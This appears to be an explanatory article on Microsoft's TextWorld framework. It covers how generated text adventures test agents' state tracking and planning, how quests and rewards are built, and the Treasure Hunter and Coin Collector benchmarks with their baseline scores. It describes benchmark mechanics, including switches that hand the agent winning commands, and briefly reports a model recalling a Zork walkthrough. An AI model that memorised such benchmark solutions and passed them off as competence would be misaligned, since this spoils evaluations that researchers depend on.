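# TextWorld: what its generated text adventures test in AI agents, and what success in them shows

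## Text adventures as a test for agents

A text adventure, also called interactive fiction, is a computer game that a person plays by reading descriptions and typing short commands. The most famous example is Zork, from 1980, which begins in a field beside a white house with a small mailbox. If the player types "open mailbox", the game reports a leaflet inside. If the player then types "take leaflet", the game prints "Taken" and waits for the next command.

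In 2018 Microsoft Research released TextWorld, an open-source Python framework that generates small text adventures and scores the programs that play them. Such a program, called an agent, reads the game's text, chooses a command, and repeats this until it wins, loses or runs out of turns. Microsoft Research's announcement, *TextWorld*, listed language understanding, memory, planning and exploration among the skills that researchers could train and test this way.

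Even the mailbox scene requires several of these skills. The player has to read the description closely enough to see that the mailbox can be opened, and then remember the leaflet, because it is no longer part of the scene after "Taken". Zork's opening lines name no goal, so the player has to explore to find one. Planning becomes necessary a little later. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (Jansen, 2021) reprints a stretch of the game in which the player climbs a tree, takes a jewelled egg from a nest, walks on to a clearing and moves a pile of leaves, uncovering a locked grating. The player will have to find whatever opens it elsewhere and come back.

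Agents also have to type commands that the game accepts. A component called the parser translates each command into a change in the game world, but it recognizes far fewer commands than a person might type. Nearly every parser accepts "take" and "go", but only some accept "swim" or "bribe". *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a 700-word vocabulary yields about 240 billion four-word commands. Perhaps 100 million of those would be recognized by the parser, and perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment.

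Jansen surveys the practical advantages of text worlds for researchers. An agent in a text world does not have to solve computer vision first. Adding an object takes a line or two of code, whereas a 3D simulator needs a 3D model. Players can also choose among dozens of verbs, while 3D simulators tend to offer a handful. However, text adventures do not test perception or physical skill.

### The game as a decision process

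Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, the paper that introduced the framework, define a text adventure as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, had used techniques from operations research to study how an agent should act in such a process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state of the world and the latest command. "Partially observable" means that the player sees only some of that state. The definition has seven elements, (S, T, A, Ω, O, R, γ):

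- S is the set of states. A state is a complete record of the game world at one moment: where the player stands, where every object lies, which doors and boxes are shut. In Zork's first state the leaflet is already in the mailbox, though the player cannot know it.
- T is the set of transition probabilities. T(s′ | s, c) is the chance that command c turns state s into state s′. Some games roll dice here, so that "go up" works three times in four and otherwise ends in a fall. TextWorld's generated games leave nothing to chance.
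- A is the set of words from which the player builds commands. Strictly speaking each action is one word, and a command is a run of words closed by a marker for the return key.
- Ω is the set of observations, meaning every text that the game could print.
- O is the set of observation probabilities. It fixes which text appears, given the state and the command just typed, and so it acts as a filter. An attempt to open a chest may produce the news that the chest is locked and nothing about what it holds.
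- R is the reward function, which attaches a number to taking an action in a state. Where a game keeps score, the points can serve as the reward.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, one point earned at turn 10 counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

The agent's task is to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at turn t and γ is the discount factor. Rewards are sparse in most text adventures. Côté and colleagues estimate that even a player who makes no mistakes gets only one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps. An agent that scores a point therefore has to work out which of its last twenty commands led to it.

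This definition sets a target but gives no method for reaching it. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994) found in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that the algorithms of the time were highly inefficient at computing the best strategy, even with a complete model of the environment. The player of a text adventure has no such model and has to infer T, O and R from the game's replies.

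### Why the latest text is not enough

Côté and colleagues illustrate partial observability with a locked blue chest. In TextWorld, a blue key opens a blue chest. The player enters a room and reads that the chest is there. In one run of the game, the player saw a blue key two rooms ago but did not take it. In another run, the player has not yet found a blue key. The text on the screen is the same in both runs, but the player should go back for the key in the first and search somewhere new in the second. A program that looks only at the latest text cannot tell the two situations apart, no matter how much it is trained.

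The game's replies make this problem worse. "Taken" might follow "take blue key" or "take red apple", so a program that forgets its last command does not know what it has just picked up. The command "inventory" lists the player's possessions, so it shows whether the player has the key, but not whether the player saw one earlier. Two neural-network agents that Côté and colleagues reviewed ignored previous observations and commands, so they had no way to deal with the chest.

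The player needs to track state, which means keeping a correct record of places, objects and their conditions from past observations. A small exercise in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this skill in isolation. An apple is in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, and a clock and a jar in Box 2. Someone puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2, and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. Working out that Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple requires applying each change in turn. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) separates two parts of the job, which are deciding, sentence by sentence, whether to update a fact or carry it forward unchanged, and working out that a held object moves with whoever holds it. For example, a key in the player's pocket is in the kitchen once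 the player is.

State tracking in this sense describes behaviour, and an agent may do it without keeping a running internal record. Tang and colleagues examined the internal activity of several older language models and found that they gathered the relevant facts only when they reached the question, rather than updating a representation of all the boxes as they read.

### Planning

A player who knows where the key is must still go back two rooms, take it, return, unlock the chest and open it, in that order. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the standard definition from automated planning, in which a plan is a sequence of actions. The plan is valid if each action is possible in the state where the agent takes it and the last one leaves the goal satisfied. Planning is the ability to find valid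 plans.

An agent can plan in two ways. In offline planning, it knows the whole problem and writes a complete solution before acting. In planning by acting, it mixes planning with observation and revises its plan as it learns. A text adventure usually requires planning by acting, because the player starts without the facts that a full plan would need. Some commands, such as "look", only gather information, and a sensible player uses turns on them before trying anything risky.

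Skill at offline planning may not carry over. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline, but no set-up got past 40% when the agent had to act step by step. They also prove that, with enough turns, acting step by step is never harder than planning offline, because an agent could always request the full description, plan as before and then carry out the plan. So the shortfall lies with the agents. The four models tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was long out of date by late 2026, so the percentages will be dated too. The tests were also stricter than a text adventure, because one impossible action ended the run. In a text adventure, it usually uses up a turn and produces an error message.

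A success rate measures only how often an agent finishes. An agent may finish by luck or by trying everything, and it may fail despite an excellent plan because of one mistake. To judge whether an agent planned, researchers have to look at the commands it issued.

### Two kinds of agent, two ways to enter a command

TextWorld was originally intended for researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward next time. Such an agent typically starts with very little knowledge and plays many practice games before it is tested.

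Most of the agents that researchers now run on text adventures are large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and then to follow instructions. A short script can connect one to a game. In *Playing With AI* (2026), the script passes each of Zork's replies to the model, enters the model's answer into the game, and keeps the whole conversation in the model's input.

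Untrained reinforcement learners and language models start with very different knowledge. Hausknecht and colleagues remarked in 2019 that artificial agents had no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it. This fairly describes an untrained reinforcement learner, but a language model has some idea of what to do with a chest from the text it was trained on.

Text adventures also differ in how the player enters a command. In parser-based play, the player composes the command word by word, and the parser may reject it. In choice-based play, the player picks from a list of options. Zork is parser-based, and TextWorld's games are too by default, but TextWorld can also give the agent a list of admissible commands, which are sure to work in the current state. Côté and colleagues say that an agent that uses this list at all is playing a choice-based game. The list reduces billions of possible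 commands to a few, and it can also reveal information. For example, if "unlock chest with blue key" is listed, the player doesn't need to remember which key opens the chest. Parser-based and choice-based scores on the same game therefore come from different tests.

### Why researchers wanted generated games

TextWorld could run the many text adventures that already existed in 2018, but Côté and colleagues also wanted generated games because a hand-written game presents every difficulty at once. The player of Zork faces hidden information, a vast space of commands, rare rewards, an unfamiliar parser and puzzles that assume common sense, all from the start. When an agent fails, nobody can tell which of these caused the failure. Success can be just as hard to interpret. Côté and colleagues ran three simple agents on 50 hand-written games, and all three got the same score on one of them, Advent,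 because the game gives every player 36 points for starting.

A game generator lets a researcher start with a simple game. The TextWorld paper gives the example of a game with one room and two objects, where the goal is to eat the edible one. The researcher can then add rooms, locked doors or longer chains of actions one at a time, and see which addition makes the agent fail. Hand-written games don't offer this control, and they are long. *TextQuests* (2025) notes that the classic titles from Infocom, Zork's publisher, can take people more than 30 hours.

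The other worry was memorisation. If a game has no random element, the same commands always lead to the same result. An agent that practises on one such game thousands of times can learn a fixed list of commands that wins it, without understanding the text. Generated games allow a cleaner test, in which the agent trains on one set of games and then plays others it has never seen.

Language models raise a new memorisation problem, since they can learn a game's solution from their training text without playing it. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025; latest version December 2026) report in their benchmark paper *TALES* that on the first move of Zork, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning summary, "I know the classic walkthrough". A model can't recall a walkthrough for a newly generated TextWorld map, but it may well have read about TextWorld's rules and stock phrases, which are the same from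 game to game.

### From a game score to general agency

General agency, the ability to pursue goals competently across many unfamiliar environments, is broader than particular skills such as planning and state tracking. This definition follows the definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which was distilled from a long list of psychologists' definitions and emphasizes environments that the agent could not fully anticipate. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates generality on a scale from G.0 to G.5. The Go program AlphaGo, which is superb at one game, sits at G.1. ChatGPT-3.5 sits at G.3 because it can handle several kinds of task, though it does none of them nearly as well as AlphaGo plays Go. An agent that had learned only to win TextWorld games would belong near AlphaGo on this scale, however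 high its score.

Testing agents on hand-written text adventures is an obvious check on their success in generated ones. Jericho, a software suite that Hausknecht and colleagues released in 2019, lets agents play dozens of such games, including Zork, and records their scores. Cui and colleagues find that the strongest language models score 100 out of 100 on cooking games built with TextWorld, while none reaches 25 on Jericho within 100 commands.

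Legg and Hutter say an intelligence test should measure what it claims to measure and predict performance on something other than itself. TextWorld can reasonably be held to the same standards, which means asking what a high or low score shows about an agent's planning, state tracking and agency in general.

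## How TextWorld builds a game, its goal and its reward

The meaning of a TextWorld score depends on what the player had to do to earn it. This is easy to inspect because TextWorld keeps a complete logical record of every world it generates. Côté and colleagues explain the record with a very small example that also shows how TextWorld sets a goal and gives rewards. The player is in a kitchen with a closed fridge that contains an apple, and wins by eating the apple.

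### The world as a list of facts

TextWorld stores a state as a list of facts. The apple game starts with four:

- at(P, kitchen): the player is in the kitchen.
- at(fridge, kitchen): the fridge is in the kitchen.
- closed(fridge): the fridge is closed.
- in(apple, fridge): the apple is in the fridge.

P stands for the player and I for the player's inventory, so in(apple, I) means that the player is carrying the apple. The winning condition is also a list of facts, here just eaten(apple). The player wins once every fact on the list is true.

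TextWorld records more facts than it shows the player. The opening text describes a kitchen with a closed fridge, which covers the first three facts. Unless the instructions mention the apple, the player has to open the fridge to learn the fourth.

Rules determine how commands change the list. The apple game needs three rules, in which C, F and R stand for any container, food item and room.

| Rule | Needs and keeps | Consumes | Creates |
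|---|---|---|---|
| open(C) | at(P, R), at(C, R) | closed(C) | open(C) |
| take(F, C) | at(P, R), at(C, R), open(C) | in(F, C) | in(F, I) |
| eat(F) | nothing | in(F, I) | eaten(F) |

To take the apple, the player has to be in the same room as the fridge, the fridge has to be open, and the apple has to be in it. If all of this is true, TextWorld deletes in(apple, fridge) and adds in(apple, I). The fridge stays open and the player stays in that room, because the rule requires those facts but doesn't delete them.

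In ordinary logic nothing gets deleted, since a true statement stays true whatever else follows from it. A program that reasoned this way would open the fridge and end up with a fridge that was both open and closed. TextWorld uses linear logic instead, which treats facts as resources that a step can use up. Côté and colleagues write the rule for opening like this:

open(C) :: $at(P, R) ⊗ $at(C, R) ⊗ closed(C) ⊸ open(C)

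The sign ⊗ joins facts that must all be true at once. Applying a rule removes the facts to the left of ⊸ and adds those to its right. A dollar sign marks a fact that the rule needs but does not remove.

Three commands win the game:

| Moment | Facts |
|---|---|
| Start | at(P, kitchen), at(fridge, kitchen), closed(fridge), in(apple, fridge) |
| After "open fridge" | at(P, kitchen), at(fridge, kitchen), open(fridge), in(apple, fridge) |
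| After "take apple from fridge" | at(P, kitchen), at(fridge, kitchen), open(fridge), in(apple, I) |
| After "eat apple" | at(P, kitchen), at(fridge, kitchen), open(fridge), eaten(apple) |

(Côté and colleagues describe the fridge as closed but print open(fridge) in the formal version of their example. They also print the rules for "put" and "insert" under each other's names.)

TextWorld uses the same rules to list the admissible commands. It checks each rule against the current facts and keeps those whose conditions hold. At the start of the apple game, of the three commands above, only "open fridge" is admissible. Once the fridge is open, the player can take the apple or close the fridge.

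By repeating this check on every state it reaches, TextWorld can list all the states in a game. Côté and colleagues' version of the kitchen also has a table, and rules for closing the fridge and for moving the apple between fridge, table and inventory. It has eight states, because the fridge is open or closed and the apple is in the fridge, on the table, in the inventory or eaten. With ten food items instead of one, the kitchen would have about two million states. The rules would be no harder to understand, but an agent could no longer learn the game by visiting every state.

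TextWorld translates the generated world into Inform 7, a programming language for writing interactive fiction, and compiles the result into a game file. Côté and colleagues chose Inform for its parser, which interprets what the player types and had been refined for more than two decades. In one of their sample games, the player takes a sandwich and then types "eat it", and the parser works out that "it" means the sandwich. Players can therefore phrase commands more freely than the limited set of rules might suggest.

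### Maps and objects

TextWorld maps a game with several rooms by random walk on a grid of squares, according to Microsoft's *Source code for textworld.generator.graph_networks*, from version 1.5.4. For a five-room game, the default grid is three squares by three. The program starts on one square and keeps moving to a randomly chosen neighbour. It creates a room the first time it visits a square, and with each move it creates a passage between the two squares if there isn't one already. The walk stops when there are five rooms.

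The walk joins all the rooms into one map, but two neighbouring rooms have no direct connection if the walk never crossed between them. A smaller grid forces the walk to double back more often, which makes the map more compact and can create loops.

The program then adds doors. It finds each room whose removal would split the map into separate parts. Where two such rooms are next to each other, it puts a door between them and chooses at random whether the door is open, closed or locked. If four rooms lie in a row, for example, the only door is between the second and third.

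All passages run north, south, east or west and work in both directions. Côté and colleagues mention hand-written games that are less orderly, such as Zork, where a trapdoor locks behind the player, and others where going north and then south does not lead back to the starting point. An agent that can map a TextWorld house may not be able to map these games.

In the 2018 design, TextWorld spreads objects evenly at random across the rooms. Portable objects can start on the floor, on a surface, in a container or in the player's inventory. By version 1.3.0, released in March 2020, the generator worked in a different order. It first creates an empty map, then builds the quest along with the objects it needs, and then adds unrelated objects, which the code calls "distractors", until it reaches the requested total. If a researcher asks for ten objects and the quest needs only an apple and a fridge,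 the generator adds eight distractors.

Random placement produces some odd houses. One sample game in the paper begins in an "unreasonably hot dish-pit" with a locked safe and a sandwich on the floor. Knowing where people usually keep things is therefore less useful in these games than one might expect, though it still helps to know what people do with them, such as opening safes and eating sandwiches.

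### How TextWorld makes a quest

A quest is a sequence of actions that wins the game, though not necessarily the only one or the shortest. Most series of possible actions would be pointless, like opening the fridge and then picking up a sock, so Côté and colleagues impose a dependency rule, under which each action must need something that the previous action created. In the apple quest, opening the fridge creates open(fridge), which is needed to take the apple, and taking the apple creates in(apple, I), which is needed to eat it. The winning condition is whatever the last action creates.

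The dependency rule alone would allow some silly quests, such as "open fridge, close fridge, open fridge", because closing the fridge requires open(fridge). TextWorld also rejects cycles, meaning sequences that return the world to an earlier state.

Walking needs special treatment because nearly every action requires the player to be in the right room. Microsoft's *Source code for textworld.generator.chaining*, also from version 1.5.4, therefore requires the action after a walk to depend on both the walk and the action before it. The sequence "take key, go east, unlock chest" is acceptable because unlocking the chest requires being in the room and holding the key. "Open fridge, go east, open chest" fails because opening the chest doesn't depend on opening the fridge.

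The same code bars the commands "look", "examine" and "inventory" from quests. The quest-length setting counts only the actions that a player who already knew everything would need, so it leaves out all searching. A player who has to look for the apple in five rooms may need many more commands than the quest length.

TextWorld can build a quest in two directions. Forward chaining starts from a given world and tries possible actions, extending each acceptable sequence step by step. This is simple but gives the researcher little control over the ending. To get a quest that ends with eating the apple, the generator has to produce all the quests it can and throw away those that end differently. The number of candidates grows too quickly for this to work with long quests or large worlds.

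Backward chaining starts from the ending and asks what must have been true just before it. The generator can add missing objects and facts on the way, so it needs hardly anything to begin with. For the apple quest, it begins with a player in an empty kitchen:

| Action, from last to first | What the generator does | State just before the action |
|---|---|---|
| eat apple | creates an apple and puts it in the inventory | at(P, kitchen), in(apple, I) |
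| take apple from fridge | creates an open fridge and moves the apple into it | at(P, kitchen), at(fridge, kitchen), open(fridge), in(apple, fridge) |
| open fridge | closes the fridge | at(P, kitchen), at(fridge, kitchen), closed(fridge), in(apple, fridge) |

The player starts in the state in the bottom row, and reading the actions from bottom to top gives the solution. The game is guaranteed to be winnable because the generator built it by working backward from a winning state.

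The generator could instead have put the apple on a table, which would have made a two-action quest. It could also have made the quest longer by having the fridge start locked, with the matching key on a table. The player would then need five actions: take the key, unlock the fridge, open it, take the apple and eat it.

In the 1.5.4 code, any fact the generator invents must involve at least one new object, so it cannot get around a problem by moving an existing table. It also discards any state that breaks the game's consistency rules. In version 1.3.0, it could not create rooms or doors while building a quest, only things to put in the rooms.

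A quest built this way is a chain of steps that requires only one kind of planning. The player has to see that the apple is behind a closed door and that the door is locked. There are no trade-offs, such as two goals that compete for the same key or an action that helps now and causes trouble later. A longer chain gives the player more steps to get right but adds no trade-offs.

### Turning facts into text

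TextWorld writes its descriptions with a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols with words or further symbols. In practice, the grammar works much like a set of fill-in-the-blank templates. For a red box, it may use the template "There is a [noun] here. It is [adjective]." It generates object names the same way, so the nouns "box" and "cup" and the adjectives "dusty" and "red" give four possible names.

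A room's description combines the descriptions of the objects in it, adds the exits, and changes as the game state changes. A key always shares its adjective with whatever it opens, so the blue key fits the blue chest. The documentation by Côté and colleagues has a less natural example, a "TextWorld style key" and a "TextWorld style locker". An agent that has noticed this convention can match keys to locks by comparing their names, without trying any of them.

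The text comes in two themes. The "house" theme describes a modern home with varied vocabulary, while the "basic" theme uses a small vocabulary and numbered names. Côté and colleagues show one game in both. In the house version, the player has to put a tiny grape on a dusty bench in a luxurious steam room. In the basic version, the grape is snack3 and the bench is stand0. The rooms, objects and solution are the same, so a gap between an agent's scores on the two versions would come from the language. The basic theme was meant to make training neural networks easier, but it also prevents a language model from using most of what it has learned about grapes and benches.

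The meaning of a score depends more on the game's instructions than on its theme. TextWorld can describe every action in the quest, describe only the last one, or give no instructions and leave the player to work out the goal. The example game in the documentation has a two-action quest, and its opening text tells the player to make sure a chest is open and then take a keycard from it, so a player can win by following the instructions. If the text mentioned only the keycard, the player would have to realise that the chest must be opened first. Two agents could both score 100% on quests of the same length, one by following a list and the other by working out the steps.

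### Rewards for progress

In the 2018 design, a generated game normally gives a reward only when the player wins. An untrained agent that learns by trial and error may never win, and so may never receive a reward to learn from. TextWorld can therefore supply an intermediate reward after every command.

The engine can do this because it tracks a sequence of actions that would win a generated game from its current state. The sequence starts as the quest, and the engine updates it after each command. If the player carries out the next action, the engine removes it from the sequence. If the player undoes some progress, the engine adds the actions needed to restore it. A command that shortens the sequence earns a positive reward, one that lengthens it earns a negative reward, and any other command earns 0.

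Microsoft's *Source code for textworld.envs.tw*, from version 1.7.0, uses only the values +1, 0 and −1. Suppose that the player of the apple game opens the fridge, looks around and then closes the fridge again:

| Command | Winning sequence afterwards | Length | Intermediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | open fridge, take apple, eat apple | 3 | |
| open fridge | take apple, eat apple | 2 | +1 |
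| look | take apple, eat apple | 2 | 0 |
| close fridge | open fridge, take apple, eat apple | 3 | −1 |

Opening and then closing the fridge returns the player to the starting state with a total reward of 0, so an agent can't collect points by repeating these actions. Winning the game gives +1 and losing it gives −1, regardless of any change in the length of the winning policy.

The reward measures progress along one particular solution, which Côté and colleagues note may not be the best one. Suppose a map has a loop, and the engine's sequence goes west and then north to reach the apple, though going north and then west is just as short. If the player goes north first, the engine adds "go south" to the front of its sequence and gives the player −1, even though the move was a good one. In Microsoft's *Source code for textworld.generator.game*, also from version 1.7.0, the engine reduces this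 problem by checking after each command whether it can cut a run of steps out of the sequence. Once the player arrives by the other route, it cuts the remaining walking steps, but it does not search for a completely different solution.

The intermediate reward also gives the player information that the text does not. In a dark house with one apple, a player who enters the east room and gets −1 learns, without looking at anything, that the apple is probably elsewhere. This help is reasonable during training, which is what Côté and colleagues propose it for. An agent that still receives it during a test has much less need to explore or to remember where it has been.

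### Settings that change the difficulty

Researchers can generate a game with a one-line command, and TextWorld's *tw-make* documents the settings. The main ones for a custom game are these:

| Setting | What it changes | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | how much there is to explore | 5 |
| Objects | how many things there are, including distractors | at least 10 |
| Quest length | how many actions the quest needs | 1 to 5 |
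| Quest breadth | how many branches a quest has | 1 to 5 |
| Parallel quests | how many separate goals there are | 1 |
| Theme | house or basic vocabulary | house |
| Instructions | whether they cover every action or only the last | every action |

Smaller options affect the wording. The instructions can merge consecutive actions into one sentence, or call a red chest "the red container", so the player has to work out which object is meant. Treasure Hunter, one of the first benchmarks built with TextWorld, varies its difficulty mainly through the number of rooms, the quest length, and the doors and locks.

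TextWorld has separate random seeds for the map, the objects, the quest and the text. A seed is a number that fixes the outcome of a random process. A researcher can therefore keep one house and change only the wording of its descriptions, to see whether an agent that solved the first version also solves the second.

The last group of settings controls what the agent sees. Besides the normal text, the program running the agent can request the description of the current room, the inventory, the list of admissible commands, all the facts that are currently true, or a full sequence of commands that wins from the current state. Côté and colleagues provide these as on-off switches. Getting the room description and inventory at every turn saves the player two commands. Getting all the facts removes partial observability, since the agent then knows that the apple is in the fridge before opening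 it, and getting the winning commands leaves nothing to solve. Two published scores on the same TextWorld game are comparable only if the researchers switched on the same information.

### Limits, and what later versions changed

Côté and colleagues were open about what the 2018 version could not do. They listed these limits:

- A quest was a single chain, in which each action depended only on the one before it. Quests in hand-written games often have several parts that come together.
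- Nothing happened unless the player did something. There were no doors that locked themselves after a few turns, and no traps that went off periodically.
- There were no other characters, and only one player.
- The text did not always flow well from one sentence to the next.

Chance played no part in the games either.

Later versions fixed the first of these. According to the changelog of TextWorld (2023), version 1.1.0 let researchers control quest breadth from February 2019. TextWorld's documentation explains that a quest with a breadth above 1 has parallel subquests. For example, to put an apple in a chest, the player may have to open the fridge and take the apple, and also open the chest, in either order. A game can also have several quests with separate goals. Each quest is worth one point unless its designer chooses otherwise, and the cooking competition relied on this scoring to give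 points for separate steps of a recipe.

Quests can now be failed as well as completed. In the 1.7.0 code, Microsoft defines a quest by a set of winning events and a set of failing events. An event is a list of facts that must all become true. Any one winning event completes the quest, and any one failing event fails it. For example, a designer could make putting the apple on the table the winning event and eaten(apple) the failing event, so a player who ate the apple would lose.

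The code also catches some mistakes that no designer listed. If the player does something irreversible that ruins the winning sequence and no action can repair it, such as eating an apple that belongs in the chest, the engine marks the quest as unfinishable. In the version of the environment that runs games directly from their logical description, the game then ends as a loss. Hand-written games are often much less forgiving. Côté and colleagues rated Zork "Cruel" on a scale by the game author Andrew Plotkin, which means that a player can make the game unwinnable with no warning before or after. An agent in Zork may carry on for hundreds of commands after it can no longer win. When a TextWorld run ends at once, the agent gets immediate feedback that it has made a mistake and doesn't use up its remaining steps on a lost game.

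Version 1.5.0, from December 2021, added optional quests, which the player can skip and still win. Some optional quests can be repeated, and if one of these gives points, the game's maximum score becomes infinite and a normalised score is meaningless. Version 1.6.0, from November 2023, let rules require that a fact be false. It also added support for PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. ALFWorld, a separate suite of household tasks, needed this support.

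Some later versions of TextWorld fixed bugs that affect old results. Until version 1.1.0, the game-making command did not always respect the requested quest length. Until version 1.2.0, in February 2020, quest tracking failed if the player did something irreversible that was unrelated to the quest, such as eating a spare apple. Until version 1.4.1, in May 2021, cooking games with more than one ingredient were impossible to win using only the listed admissible commands, so a low score on such a game from before then may not reflect the agent's ability.

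In the 1.7.0 code, the world still changes only when the player acts, and chance plays no part. The changelog up to version 1.6.0 mentions no characters besides the player. These limits remove some of the hardest parts of acting in an unfamiliar environment. An agent never has to guess what someone else wants or will do next, and a valid plan stays valid unless the agent's own actions spoil it.

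## Treasure Hunter and Coin Collector: finding an object in an unknown map

One of the simplest tasks for an agent in a generated house is to find an object. Researchers at Microsoft built two games around this task in 2018, Treasure Hunter and Coin Collector. The agents in the early experiments were hand-built programs and small neural networks, and their scores are of only historical interest now that most researchers use language models. The games are still worth understanding because they have so few parts that a failure has only a few possible causes.

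### Treasure Hunter

Côté and colleagues adapted Treasure Hunter from a 3D maze task by Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2017), in which a coloured object near the start indicated what the agent should look for. In the text version, the generator puts the player and two objects in random places on a random TextWorld map, chooses one object as the target, and names it in the opening message. Picking up the target scores +1, picking up the other object scores −1, and either one ends the game. An agent that runs out of turns scores 0.

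The second object tests memory. If the map held only the target, an agent could win by taking the first object it found. An agent that does this with two objects, and is equally likely to find either one first, averages 0, the same score as an agent that never picks up anything. The opening message names the target, so the agent has to remember the name for the whole search. Researchers can remove this difficulty by repeating the objective at every turn.

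The game has 30 levels in three modes:

| Levels | Mode | Rooms | Quest length | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | easy | 5 | 1 to 5 | none: no doors, and nothing in the rooms but the two objects |
| 11 to 20 | medium | 10 | 2 to 10 | closed doors, and containers that may hide the target |
| 21 to 30 | hard | 20 | 3 to 20 | locked doors and locked containers as well |

Côté and colleagues generated 100 games per level. Each agent played each game only once, so that it could not memorise the map, and had at most 1,000 steps per game. Two of the agents had competed in a competition for programs that play text adventures. BYU, by Fulda and colleagues (2017), used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, to guess which verbs go with which nouns. Golovin, by Kostka and colleagues (2017), picked keywords from a scene's description and looked for matching commands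 in a large collection taken from game solutions and tutorials. The third agent chose at random from the list of admissible commands.

The table gives each agent's average score, followed by the average number of steps it took:

| Level | Random, from the list | BYU | Golovin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 in 10 steps | 0.75 in 85 | 0.78 in 18 |
| 5 | −0.16 in 19 | −0.33 in 989 | −0.35 in 136 |
| 20 | 0.21 in 75 | 0.02 in 962 | 0.04 in 908 |
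| 30 | 0.26 in 108 | 0.04 in 927 | 0.04 in 919 |

The scores are hard to interpret without the step counts. Golovin scored 0.04 at level 20 and averaged 908 steps, so in most games it searched almost to the limit and found neither object. At level 5, where it scored −0.35, it usually did pick up an object, after 136 steps on average, but it took the wrong one about twice as often as the right one.

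A likely reason is the distance to the target. At level 1 the quest is a single action, so the target should be in the starting room. At level 5 the quest takes two or three actions, which puts the target a room or two away, while the other object can be anywhere, including the starting room. An agent that takes the first object it sees will then lose more often than it wins. Distance doesn't explain why the random agent's score was positive again at the harder levels.

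BYU's result at level 5 looks like a recording error. A score of −0.33 requires at least 33 losses in 100 games, and a loss ends the game. Since the games averaged 989 steps, those losses would have had to come at around step 966 or later.

The random agent played an easier game than BYU and Golovin, so the table also doesn't show that random choice beats Golovin at exploring. The random agent chose from a list that contained only commands that work, so it never wasted a turn on a command the parser rejected. The list also included the command to take the target whenever the target was within reach. BYU and Golovin had to compose their own commands. Côté and colleagues used the list because an agent that composed random commands would mostly produce nonsense, and they offer the random scores only as a rough guide to how difficult the levels are.

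### Coin Collector and the cost of wandering

Treasure Hunter mixes several difficulties: finding the right words, getting through doors, remembering a name and searching a map. In *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018) removed nearly all of these except the search. In their game, Coin Collector, the rooms form a chain. The player starts at one end, and a coin, the only object to pick up, lies at the other. The only reward is +1 for taking the coin.

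The game accepts five commands: "go north", "go south", "go east", "go west" and "take coin". The agent builds its commands from two verbs and five nouns, which gives ten combinations, half of them useless (such as "take north" and "go coin"). In one sample game, the player starts in a cookhouse with an exit to the south. That exit leads to a study with exits north and west. The text lists the exits but not where they lead.

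A game's level is the length of the shortest solution. The experiments used levels up to 30, though TextWorld's *Coin Collector* documentation allows up to 300. The mode sets how many dead ends there are:

- In easy mode there are none, so the map is a winding corridor.
- In medium mode each room on the path also has one dead-end room next to it. Yuan and colleagues call these "distractor" rooms.
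- In hard mode each room on the path has two. Rooms along the middle of the path then have exits in all four directions, of which one leads forward, one leads back and two lead nowhere.

A hard game at level 30 can have 90 rooms.

An agent that relies on chance does worse here than one might expect. Suppose it starts at one end of a plain corridor, L moves long, and picks an exit at random in each room. Number the rooms from 0, and let eₖ be the average number of moves it takes to get from room k to room k + 1 for the first time.

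- Room 0 has only one exit, so e₀ = 1.
- In any later room the wanderer goes forward half the time. The other half it goes back one room, and then needs eₖ₋₁ moves to return and another eₖ to get past. So eₖ = 1 + ½(eₖ₋₁ + eₖ), which simplifies to eₖ = eₖ₋₁ + 2.

The average is therefore 1 move for the first room, 3 for the second, 5 for the third, and 2k + 1 in general. The first L odd numbers add up to L², so a corridor of 10 moves takes 100 moves on average and a corridor of 30 takes 900.

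These figures are optimistic. If every room on the path also has two dead ends, the same reasoning gives 3L² + 2L moves, or 320 and 2,760. An untrained agent in Coin Collector does even worse because it chooses among ten commands rather than among exits, and in a corridor only two of those commands move it. This raises the averages for the plain corridor to 5L(L + 1) turns, or 550 and 4,650.

Yuan and colleagues ended most training games after 50 commands. An agent that chooses commands at random will hardly ever reach the coin in a long map within that limit, and if it never does, it gets no reward to learn from.

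The calculation also casts some doubt on Treasure Hunter's difficulty levels. At level 30 the quest should take 20 actions, and an agent moving at random would need 400 moves to get through a plain corridor of that length. Yet the random agent finished in 108 steps on average and found the target more often than not, so many of these games must have been easier than their level suggests. Côté and colleagues also show a level-20 game in which the target is two rooms from the player, behind two closed doors. If that is the starting position, five commands would win a game whose quest length should be 10. An early bug in TextWorld, which sometimes produced quests of a different length than requested, may be the cause.

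### Why an agent without memory goes in circles

A trained agent of this kind estimates the total future reward that would follow each command, with later rewards discounted, and chooses the command with the highest estimate. It doesn't choose randomly during testing, so the same input always leads to the same command. In Coin Collector, the same state also always produces the same text, as Yuan and colleagues specify in the later version of their paper.

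Now suppose an agent sees only the current room. It goes north from a study, finds a dead end and comes back. The study's description hasn't changed, so the agent goes north again, and it repeats this until it runs out of turns. It can also get stuck without a dead end. If one room's text leads it to go west, and the text of the room to the west leads it to go east, it will walk back and forth between the two.

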